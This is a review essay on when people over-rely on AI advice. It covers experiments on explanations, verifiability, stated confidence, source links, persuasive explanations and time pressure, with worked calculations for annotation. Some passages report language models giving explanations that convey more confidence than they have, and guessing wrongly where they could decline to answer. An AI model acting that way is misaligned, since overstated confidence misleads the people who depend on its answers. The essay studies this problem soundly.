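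The researchers recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, with about 100 in each group after exclusions. In two of the tasks, participants labelled 50 reviews of beers or books as positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Participants earned money for each right answer and, in the review tasks, a bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they could not reach by accepting every AI answer.

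For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases. For the test questions, one researcher wrote short arguments, including arguments for the wrong options. Some groups saw an explanation only for the AI's answer, and others also saw one for its second choice.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights explaining that answer were added. Adding explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in this task or the others. But for beer reviews and test questions, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more willing to accept its advice in both cases.

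For book reviews, however, explanations of the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of its errors in this task were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI make obvious mistakes and learned to ignore it, since they received feedback after every review. In the sample of comments analysed, 30% of participants in the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% in the law test.

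The confidence score was also hard to improve on, because in each set of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 reviews with the lowest confidence. To add to the score, an explanation had to help people find errors that the score did not already indicate.

Bansal and colleagues used the same split in an adaptive display. It highlighted evidence for both answers when the model's confidence was low, and only for the predicted answer when it was high. This made people less likely to agree with low-confidence predictions, but final accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants still had to solve those cases themselves.

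Participants' comments suggest that few of them used explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Of 409 comments, 138 mentioned using the explanation, but only 17 described using it for this, while 29 described using it to read faster.

### Making errors cheaper to find

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. An explanation gives them little reason to check if reading it is about as much work as doing the task, but over-reliance should fall if the explanation makes checking much easier. These results could also mean that people cannot help being swayed by explanations, but Vasconcelos and colleagues argue against that reading.

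The five studies used mazes because these let the researchers vary the difficulty of the task and of the explanation separately. In total, 731 people had to find which of four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to people's accuracy of 83.5% in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted. When the AI's answer was wrong, this path went through a wall.

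The table shows how much each change reduced over-reliance. The figures are estimates from a statistical model, apparently in log-odds rather than percentage points. A figure of 1.74 would mean that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 5.7 times as high without the highlighted path.

| Change | Maze | Reduction in over-reliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path added | 10 × 10 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
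| Highlighted path added | 25 × 25 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Highlighted path added | 50 × 50 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | 25 × 25 | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | 50 × 50 | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | 50 × 50 | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The highlighted path clearly helped in the largest mazes. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but worked no better than no explanation, presumably because they were laborious to follow. A larger bonus also reduced over-reliance, whether or not people saw the path.

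In an exploratory study with the largest mazes, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, which shows that people reject an answer when they can see at once that it is wrong. But a program that can mark the illegal step has already detected the error, so it could withhold the answer instead.

The last study measured how much participants valued the explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between a maze with only the AI's answer, worth 100 credits, and one with an explanation, worth fewer. They gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for written directions, or just under 2 cents per maze at the study's exchange rate.

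The evidence that explanations help more on harder tasks is weaker than the evidence that easy explanations help. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat the smallest mazes as showing no difference, but the interval there (−1.68 to 2.17) includes the effect found in the largest ones. Everyone in a pretest had also solved the small mazes they used, so there was probably little over-reliance to reduce. Like the regressions of Bhan and colleagues, the comparison between maze sizes does not test whether the benefits themselves differ.

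A task closer to annotation gave less encouraging results. Before the maze experiments, the same researchers had begun two studies in which people answered questions about one or five Wikipedia paragraphs, with the AI's answer highlighted in the text. They stopped both early because there appeared to be no large effect. Many participants had skimmed the five paragraphs for key words, so the version intended to be hard was not very hard, and highlighting could save little effort.

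### Explanations that settle the question

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A valid path through a maze proves that the exit can be reached, and anyone can follow it, whereas highlighted words in a film review don't prove that the label is correct.

They compare this with a class of mathematical problems whose solutions may take extremely long to find but are quick to check. The AI does the slow search and the person does the quick check. This can help even if the AI is less accurate than the person, because the person needs to solve only the cases where the check fails.

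Most explanations in earlier experiments did not allow such a check. Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of task and explanation and ask whether people working with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five cases where the explanation let them verify the answer, including the mazes and two kinds of factual question. They did not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three they did, but people who had the AI without an explanation did equally well or also beat both, so the explanation may have added nothing.

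The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Whether an explanation "enables verification" is also partly a matter of judgement, and they describe it as a spectrum. In the maze task, for example, a valid path proves that the AI's suggested exit is correct, but an invalid path does not prove that the exit is unreachable.

Small changes to a task can remove the benefit. If a person has to choose the nearest of three exits and the AI highlights a path to one, the path shows that this exit can be reached but not that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit. An annotator choosing between similar labels has the same problem when an explanation gives evidence only for the suggested label.

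By this argument, an explanation does not have to be faithful to the model, as long as it gives evidence a person can check. A list of a model's thousands of weights would be faithful but useless for checking one label.

The experiment by Pafla and colleagues is a difficult case for this account. Fok and Weld give a highlighted passage from a trusted source as an example of an explanation that can verify a factual answer, but highlighting the answer in the text did not make Pafla's participants significantly more accurate. One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", which appears in the text beside "posthumously", but the expected answer was "Khagan". Highlighting made the wrong answer easy to find but not easy to rule out. The texts were also only 125 to 175 words long, so highlighting could save little reading.

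### A rule for when to check

The cost argument can be written as a simple rule. Checking a label is worthwhile if

(1 − p) · d · V > c · t

Here p is the chance that the AI's label is right, d is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, and V is the value of correcting that error. A check takes t seconds and each second of the annotator's time costs c, so a check costs ct.

Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and finds 80% of errors, a correction is worth 50 cents, and time costs 0.3 cents per second. At p = 0.90, the expected gain from checking is 0.10 × 0.8 × 50 = 4 cents and the cost is 3 cents, so checking is worthwhile. At p = 0.95, the gain falls to 2 cents, which is less than the cost. If an explanation halves the checking time, the cost falls to 1.5 cents and checking is worthwhile again.

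These numbers are illustrative, although the cost of time is close to the $4 for 20 minutes that most of the maze participants received. Solving the rule for p shows that checking is worthwhile when p is below 1 − c · t/(d · V). The table shows how this threshold changes when the other values stay the same.

| Situation | Check if p is below |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.925 |
| Explanation halves the checking time | 0.963 |
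| Explanation adds ten seconds of reading | 0.85 |
| Persuasive explanation halves the chance of finding an error | 0.85 |
| Correction worth 5 cents instead of 50 | 0.25 |

An explanation can therefore make checking less worthwhile by taking longer to read or by hiding errors. A short, persuasive explanation might halve both the checking time and d, which would leave the threshold unchanged but look like an improvement to anyone who measured only speed.

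The rule doesn't account for right labels that a check makes wrong. If f is the chance that a check overturns a right label, and each such mistake also costs V, the gain falls by p · f · V. With p = 0.90 and f = 0.05, the loss is 2.25 cents. The gain drops from 4 cents to 1.75 cents, which is less than the 3 cents of checking time. This matters in practice because Si's participants rejected 13% of right verdicts when they saw only an explanation.

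A sensible decision not to check will sometimes leave an error in place. At p = 0.95, one unchecked label in 20 is wrong, and accepting it counts as over-reliance once the truth is known. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy rather than the outcome, and consider relying on the AI appropriate if it could be expected to do better than the person. Their definition suits the rule, but it requires good estimates of how accurate the AI and the person are.

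### How well the rule fits

In the maze studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check and when a right answer was worth more. Both effects are in the direction the rule predicts. But the researchers judged the effort of checking by the size of the maze and the form of the explanation and did not time it, so the studies cannot show whether people responded to seconds saved as the rule requires.

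They also kept the AI's accuracy at about 80%, so they did not test the effect of p. In the census experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people were more willing to take the AI's answer when they saw a score above 80%. This is some evidence for the effect the rule predicts, although the participants could not look up the true answer.

The size of the bonus effect fits less well. With the AI right 80% of the time and d at 0.8, a bonus of 1 cent makes a check worth 0.16 cents, which pays for about half a second. A bonus of 50 cents makes a check worth 8 cents, which pays for about 27 seconds. People who cared only about money should have accepted nearly everything at 1 cent and checked far more at 50. The measured odds of over-reliance changed only about 2.5-fold. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes, and many people probably want to be right even when it earns them almost nothing.

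Si's participants departed from the rule in the opposite direction. Those who saw both the paragraphs and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, about 1.7 minutes longer than those who saw only the explanation. Their accuracy was the same where the explanation was right and eight points higher where it was wrong, but that difference was not significant. At 0.3 cents per second, the extra time costs about 31 cents per claim. Accuracy over all claims rose by less than two points, so a corrected answer would have to be worth about $17 to justify the extra time. Participants may have read the paragraphs because they were on the screen, without considering whether reading them was worth the time.

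The rule therefore describes a general tendency better than individual decisions. Annotators usually don't know p or d, and can't tell how long a check will take until they start. The benefits of checking may also go to someone other than the annotator. Someone paid per label loses money by checking slowly, while the correction benefits whoever uses the data.

A direct test would hide the source text behind a button and record each click as a decision to check. Researchers could then independently vary the accuracy of the suggestions, the length of the source and the payment for a correct label. If annotators follow the rule, the share of labels they check should change with all three, and a shorter check should have the same effect as a proportionally larger payment.

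### Scoring the explanation

Another way to help annotators decide what to check is to rate each explanation automatically and display the rating. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believing Without Seeing*, proposing two scores for models that answer questions about images.

Visual fidelity is the share of an explanation's visual details that a second model can confirm. A language model turns the details into yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answers them from the image. In one example, a model is asked what time of day a photograph shows and answers "noon". Its explanation mentions a clock on a building and shadows from a sun at its highest point. Only the clock is in the photograph, so one of the two details is confirmed and visual fidelity is 0.50.

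Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. The method first masks the possible answers in the explanation. Another model then estimates how strongly the remaining text implies each one:

contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all answers

In the example, support is 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon, and 0.01 each for dawn and morning. Contrastiveness is 0.98/1.72 = 0.57. The explanation fits noon, but it also fits afternoon, which is the right answer. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.28.

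*Fool Me Once?* shows why two scores are needed. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's finding was right. Factually correct explanations helped people when the finding was right but misled them into agreeing when it was wrong. Poor explanations could help people notice a wrong finding or make them doubt a right one. A score based only on factual details would therefore rate some misleading explanations highly. Measuring contrastiveness may identify a few of these, if their details are true but fit another answer equally well.

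He and colleagues tested their scores with people who could see the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the image, much like a blind user who relies on a description. Participants judged whether answers from LLaVA, a small open model, were right, or answered "unsure". The "unsure" responses were left out of the analysis. Half of the 100 answers for each set of questions were wrong, and each display received 300 judgements.

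On multiple-choice questions, showing the product of the two scores raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing only the explanation. Over-reliance fell by 15.4 points and under-reliance by 5.3. Showing either score alone reduced over-reliance by only about 2 to 4 points. Showing a random number did not produce the same improvement, so the benefit did not come simply from displaying a score.

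Participants did about as well when the same scores appeared under the wrong name or as "AI confidence". They were evidently using the number as a sign of whether the answer was right, without needing to understand what it measured. The result is similar to that of displaying a probability score, except that people here had no image to check.

Part of the benefit may come from a second opinion, since GPT-4o is a stronger model than LLaVA and could see the image. Visual fidelity separated right from wrong answers less well when GPT-4o checked its own explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o's right answers scored 0.085 higher than its wrong ones on average, compared with 0.181 for LLaVA. For contrastiveness, the differences were similar, at 0.248 for GPT-4o and 0.243 for LLaVA. Showing people GPT-4o's own answer might help as much as showing them its rating of LLaVA's explanation,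 and it would be useful to compare the two.

He and colleagues also replaced the numbers with short descriptions of which details GPT-4o had confirmed (visual fidelity) and which other answers the explanation would fit (contrastiveness). The visual fidelity descriptions improved accuracy and reduced over-reliance compared with the number, but the contrastiveness descriptions reduced accuracy. A list of unconfirmed details could also help annotators who can see the image check it faster, by showing them where to look first. The experiment could not test this because its participants could not see the image.

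## Stated confidence and length of explanation in language-model answers

Most people who use a language model never see a probability. They judge how sure the model is from the wording of its answer and explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probability and with the true answers.

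### Two gaps

People's estimates can be worse than the model's in two ways. The calibration gap is the difference between people's calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people's estimates and the model's separate right answers from wrong ones. Separation is again the chance that a right answer has a higher estimate than a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

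Suppose a language model labels 20 film reviews. It gives ten labels a probability of 90% and gets nine right, then gives the other ten 60% and gets six right, so its calibration error is zero. Pairing each of the 15 right labels with each of the 5 wrong ones makes 75 pairs. The right label has the higher probability in 36 pairs, and the two tie in 33. Counting a tie as half, the model's discrimination is 52.5/75 = 0.70.

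Three people who see only the explanations might give these estimates:

| Estimate for the first ten labels | Estimate for the other ten | Calibration error | Calibration gap | Discrimination | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |

The second person knows that a quarter of the labels are wrong but not which ones. The third is far too trusting but would still start with the half that most needs checking. An annotator with time to check only some of the labels therefore needs good discrimination more than good calibration.

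### What people believed

Steyvers and colleagues used three models from 2022 to 2024. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For multiple choice, the internal probability was the probability the model gave to its chosen letter. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability the model gave to "true".

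In the first experiment, 122 people each judged 40 answers with the models' standard explanations. The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which 179 other people saw explanations worded to reflect the model's internal probability.

| Whose estimate | Calibration error: GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o | Discrimination: GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's internal probability | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
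| People, standard explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With standard explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19 for all three models. The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-4o it was only 0.02, so the paper's statement that the model's error was much lower in every case is too strong.

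The choice of questions, many of which were ones on which the models had low confidence, may explain some of the overestimation. GPT-4o was right on 63% of the selected trivia questions but 85% of a larger sample, so people who expected its usual accuracy would overestimate its accuracy on the selected questions. This can't explain much of the result for PaLM 2, which was right on 50% of the selected questions and 51% of the full set. It also doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

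People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did not do much better either. With GPT-3.5, their discrimination was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, and there was no good evidence of a real difference.

### Longer and surer

The second experiment used nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of the model's stated confidence in its answer ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with three formats (a long explanation, a short one or a single sentence without reasons). GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones a median of 34, while the single sentences had about 9.

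People believed an answer more when the model sounded more confident, and also when its explanation was longer, regardless of how confident it sounded. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single sentences, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference.

Both figures are close to chance, probably because of the design. Each question appeared with all three tones, so people who relied on tone were using a cue unrelated to whether the answer was right.

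The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of length, because a longer explanation also contains more arguments. Asking for a different tone can also change the content. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen answer A to a physics question, but when the researchers asked for a short explanation of why it was not sure, it ended by giving D as the correct answer. In a further experiment with 81 people, the researchers reduced this problem by having the model rewrite its standard explanation in a different tone. The results were similar, which makes it more likely that tone itself affects belief.

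### Matching the wording to the probability

Steyvers and colleagues filtered the answers from the second experiment to find out what would happen if a model's stated confidence matched its internal probability. For GPT-3.5, they kept only the estimates where the two matched: "not sure" for probabilities of 65% or less, "somewhat sure" for those between 65% and 75%, and "sure" for those above 75%.

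Both gaps narrowed for all three models. For GPT-3.5, the calibration gap fell from 0.16 to 0.05 and the discrimination gap from 0.16 to 0.06. For GPT-4o, people's calibration error fell below the model's.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was 0.649 and calibration error 0.203, both still better than with standard explanations. Nobody in the experiment saw a series of answers with matched wording. People who did might learn that "not sure" was a reliable warning and pay more attention to it.

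UC Irvine (2025), where most of the researchers worked, announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and said language models can learn to give such explanations. The study changed only the prompts, however. The researchers first had to get the model's answer and its probability, then ask for an explanation in the right tone. An annotation tool could do the same if it has access to the model's probabilities.

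Matched wording improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one, much like the participants who saw probability scores in the census experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy.

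Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations convey more confidence than the model has in its answers. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model also generates the explanation after selecting an answer, so it may produce whatever text best fits that answer. The experiments did not test either idea.

### Explanations and sources

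People who can look something up can replace an answer they doubt. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* with 308 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to three sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once (a 2×2×2 design).

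The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They wrote the explanations with GPT-4o and took real, mostly accurate links from Perplexity, an AI search engine.

Response times run from when the question appeared until the participant clicked to continue, so they include reading time. The table lists them in seconds, converted from the published minutes.

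| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy over both | Time when it was right | Time when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 63 s | 53 s |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 65 s | 63 s |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 74 s | 83 s |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 78 s | 86 s |

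Explanations made people agree more often with Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. People agreed with right answers more often than wrong ones only when the answers included sources.

Theta was right half the time, much less often than a current model. If the rates in the table stayed the same, people would be more accurate with sources and an explanation than with sources alone once the model was right on more than about 57% of questions. If the model was right on 90%, they would be 74% accurate with both and 69% with sources alone. Accepting every answer would make them 90% accurate, so most of their errors would come from rejecting right answers. The rates would probably change, though, because people often disagreed with Theta on questions where the true answer is surprising.

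A person's quick answer is not a reliable sign that the AI's advice was right. When people saw only Theta's answer, they responded significantly faster when it was wrong, whereas people in the experiment by Pafla and colleagues were faster when the AI was right. The results probably differ because Kim and colleagues picked questions on which the wrong answer seems more plausible. People may be quick to accept whatever they already find believable.

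Explanations had no significant effect on response time. The explanation about Brazil has about 80 words after the answer, which would take roughly 20 seconds to read at an ordinary speed, but explanations added an average of only 2 seconds when Theta was right and 10 when it was wrong. People must have skimmed them or spent less time thinking about the question. Their self-reported confidence still rose on a seven-point scale, from 4.55 to 5.26 for right answers and from 4.92 to 5.47 for wrong ones.

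Sources took extra time, mainly because of the participants who opened them. Participants clicked on a link in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never did. Those who clicked took 2.11 minutes per question, compared with 1.08 for those who did not. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 37% of the time if they had clicked and 24% if they had not, though this difference may be partly due to the kind of person who clicks. Even after opening a source, participants accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

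Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave "yes" as the answer but then listed populations of 213 million and about 430 million. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. This fits Si and colleagues' finding that contradictions were the most common reason for rejecting a wrong explanation. However, the contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, and those questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons.

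### Persuasive explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, the May 2026 experiment on predicting incomes and grades, varied the tone of explanations for GPT-4o's predictions, which Kim and colleagues did not do. Participants saw the prediction alone or with an explanation. The prompt for the explanation asked for no particular style, a persuasive style, or a style full of propaganda and logical fallacies. One explanation in the last style described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

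The type of explanation significantly affected reliance (F(3,312) = 3.15, p = 0.03) but not accuracy (F(3,312) = 0.91, p = 0.44). Reliance was highest with the neutral explanations and seemed to drop with the most extreme ones, which some people may have found ridiculous.

People can rely on a model more without becoming more accurate if their acceptance of its wrong predictions rises more than their acceptance of its right ones. GPT-4o was right on roughly 70% of the cases. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 3 percentage points more of its right predictions and 7 points more of its wrong ones. They gain 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points of accuracy from the right predictions and lose 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points from the wrong ones.

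People distinguished best between right and wrong predictions when they saw the prediction alone. In the explanation groups, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The researchers had not planned this comparison and report no significance test for it, so the evidence is tentative.

Response times also differed between the groups (F(3,312) = 3.00, p = 0.03), mainly because people were much slower with the extreme explanations. These times exclude the period in which the explanation appeared. The software showed the text word by word to encourage people to read it and to imitate a chatbot. Each word had a 25% chance of being preceded by a 250-millisecond pause, which averages 62.5 milliseconds per word, or 12.5 seconds for a 200-word explanation. The answer buttons appeared only after the full explanation.

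Leaving out the wait for the text understates how much time explanations take. An annotator who has to wait 12.5 seconds loses that time even if the decision afterwards is quick. The extreme group was slowest even though its members could study the case while the words were appearing. Length is an unlikely cause, because the explanations were similarly long in all three styles. People may have gone back to the facts because they distrusted the text, or the exaggerations may have distracted them.

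The slowdown is still only modest evidence. This analysis was also exploratory, times varied widely in the groups with persuasive explanations, and the type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation. The experiment does show fairly clearly that more time did not come with better decisions.

### An explanation of something else

If people trust an answer more because it comes with a fluent paragraph, an irrelevant paragraph might raise their trust just as much. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. A forecasting program made the predictions, SHAP scored the factors behind them, and a language model turned the scores into a narrative. Judges then estimated the size of each forecast's error and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

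All the judges were language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the narratives. The study is therefore weak evidence about people.

| What the judge saw in addition to the data | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No narrative | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The right narrative | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| A narrative about a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Confidence was significantly higher with the right narrative than with none. The increase with the placebo, a narrative about a different week, was almost as large but not quite significant (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. Their results are consistent with this, but the effect is small, and in another of their experiments, adding a narrative to the same data did not significantly raise confidence.

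The researchers found a larger effect when they corrupted the data by changing the household's recent consumption to values that made no sense for the season. They ran the forecast again and had the language models write narratives explaining the result. Judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a narrative and only 15% with one. On normal data, they correctly accepted 95.0% of forecasts without a narrative and 98.3% with one. The narratives thus made the judges more willing to call a forecast reliable, whether or not the data was corrupted. In annotation, the corresponding risk is that a well-written explanation could lead people to accept a label for a garbled or incomplete text. It would be worth running the same test with human judges, since a person with common sense should be able to notice that something is wrong.

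### How well current models signal uncertainty

A model can also signal uncertainty by declining to answer. Ordinary tests score a wrong answer the same as no answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. On this test, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right.

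The test also has a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and gives no full answer to the other 30, the rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

As of late 2026, results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* differ widely between models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model, with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. The difference between those two figures is about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, so the model guessed wrongly on somewhat more than half of the 21 questions it failed to answer correctly.

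A model can have a low rate without knowing a lot or being good at judging what it knows. A model that refused every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. For annotation, the number of wrong labels matters as well as the rate. Suppose one model labels 80% of items correctly and has a rate of 50%, while another labels 60% correctly and has a rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 items, the first leaves 100 wrong labels and passes 100 items to a person. The second leaves only 20 wrong labels but passes on 380 items. The better choice depends on how serious an error is and how much it costs to have a person label an item.

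Declining to answer gives an annotator only a yes-or-no signal, and the test covers factual recall, not labelling. Burleigh's comparison of three small models is more relevant to annotation. The best model's stated confidence separated right from wrong judgements better than internal probabilities did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, although the tasks differed. People who saw such a number would have more information than people who had to guess the model's confidence from its tone.

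*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization (2026)* argues that the usual measure of calibration error misses much of the problem. For example, GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Similarly, in annotation, a model would label a film review positive nearly every time even though readers are evenly divided on it. The paper also argues that calibration matters especially when a model must decide whether to act, look for more evidence or ask for help. A model that labels some items and passes the rest to a person makes that decision for every item.

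## Time pressure and the moment at which advice appears

When a model passes a doubtful item to a person, the annotation tool can still show the model's best guess, either with the item or only after the annotator gives a first answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) compared the two arrangements with and without an on-screen timer.

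### Medicines for aliens

Participants recruited online played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules for working out its treatment. One alien had thirst, vomiting, bloating, a migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog led to low blood pressure, and an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure could take tranquillisers. Vitamins would also have worked, through another chain of rules, but tranquillisers were the better answer because they treated more of the symptoms.

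A simulated AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of aliens, a suboptimal but effective one for 20%, and a wrong one for 20%. These scored 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively, so copying every recommendation would score 0.70 on average. The AI's explanation was an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, which made it easy to check whether a medicine worked, but not whether it was the best one.

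The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions: no AI, advice shown with the puzzle, advice shown after a first answer that the participant could then change, or a random mix of the three. They created time pressure with two countdowns, one for the whole shift and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. Participants could keep working after the 60 seconds ran out.

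The study measured over-reliance as the share of suboptimal or wrong recommendations that participants copied. This is broader than the usual definition because it includes people who checked a suboptimal medicine, found that it worked and did not look for a better one.

### Habits learned under pressure

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without timers. The times in the table are averages per puzzle. When advice appeared after a first answer, the times presumably cover both answers.

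| Condition | Accuracy, no timer | Time | Over-reliance | Accuracy, timer | Time | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.58 | 63 s | – | 0.59 | 41 s | – |
| Advice first | 0.74 | 48 s | 0.51 | 0.72 | 39 s | 0.56 |
| Advice after | 0.75 | 65 s | 0.37 | 0.75 | 56 s | 0.42 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 61 s | 0.59 | 0.65 | 44 s | 0.65 |

Without timers, people were about equally accurate with advice first and advice after, but they were significantly faster, by 17 seconds, with advice first. Over-reliance was also higher with advice first, but the only significant differences in over-reliance were between the mixed condition and advice after.

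With advice first, the timers did not significantly increase over-reliance (p = 0.13), but the design was poorly suited to detecting an effect. People who started without a timer worked more slowly in that shift than in their next untimed one, which came after a timed shift. They had apparently learned to work quickly and kept doing so, though practice may also have made them faster. Because the shifts alternated, only a quarter of the untimed shifts came from people who had not yet seen a timer, so the "no timer" columns mostly describe people who had already learned to hurry.

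### One kind of shift per person

Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 316 people each worked a single 20-minute shift, either with timers or without.

| Condition | Accuracy, no timer | Time | Over-reliance | Accuracy, timer | Time | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 s | – | 0.51 | 44 s | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 s | 0.41 | 0.74 | 41 s | 0.59 |
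| Advice after | 0.79 | 79 s | 0.36 | 0.76 | 55 s | 0.44 |
| Mixed | 0.73 | 76 s | 0.50 | 0.73 | 54 s | 0.44 |

Without timers, the three conditions with AI did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or over-reliance. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were significantly faster than people in the other two conditions and over-relied significantly more, but accuracy still did not differ significantly. Time pressure raised over-reliance in the advice-first condition from 0.41 to 0.59 (p = 0.008).

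The paper concludes that pressure changes the trade-off between the types of assistance. For that to be true, the gap between advice first and advice after would have to be larger under pressure. The gap in over-reliance grew from 0.05 to 0.15, but the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.09 for this 0.10 increase. The gap in time grew by 11 seconds, with a standard error of about 9. Both changes are in the expected direction, but neither is clearly more than chance.

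The extra over-reliance may also have reduced accuracy by an amount the experiment was too small to detect. Under pressure, over-reliance was 15 points higher with advice first than with advice after. Over-reliance was possible on only 40% of puzzles, so the increase affects about 6% of all answers. Even if people would otherwise have chosen the best medicine in all of those cases, average accuracy would fall by at most 4.5 points, because half of the bad recommendations still earned half a point. The observed difference in accuracy was 2 points, with a standard error of about 2.

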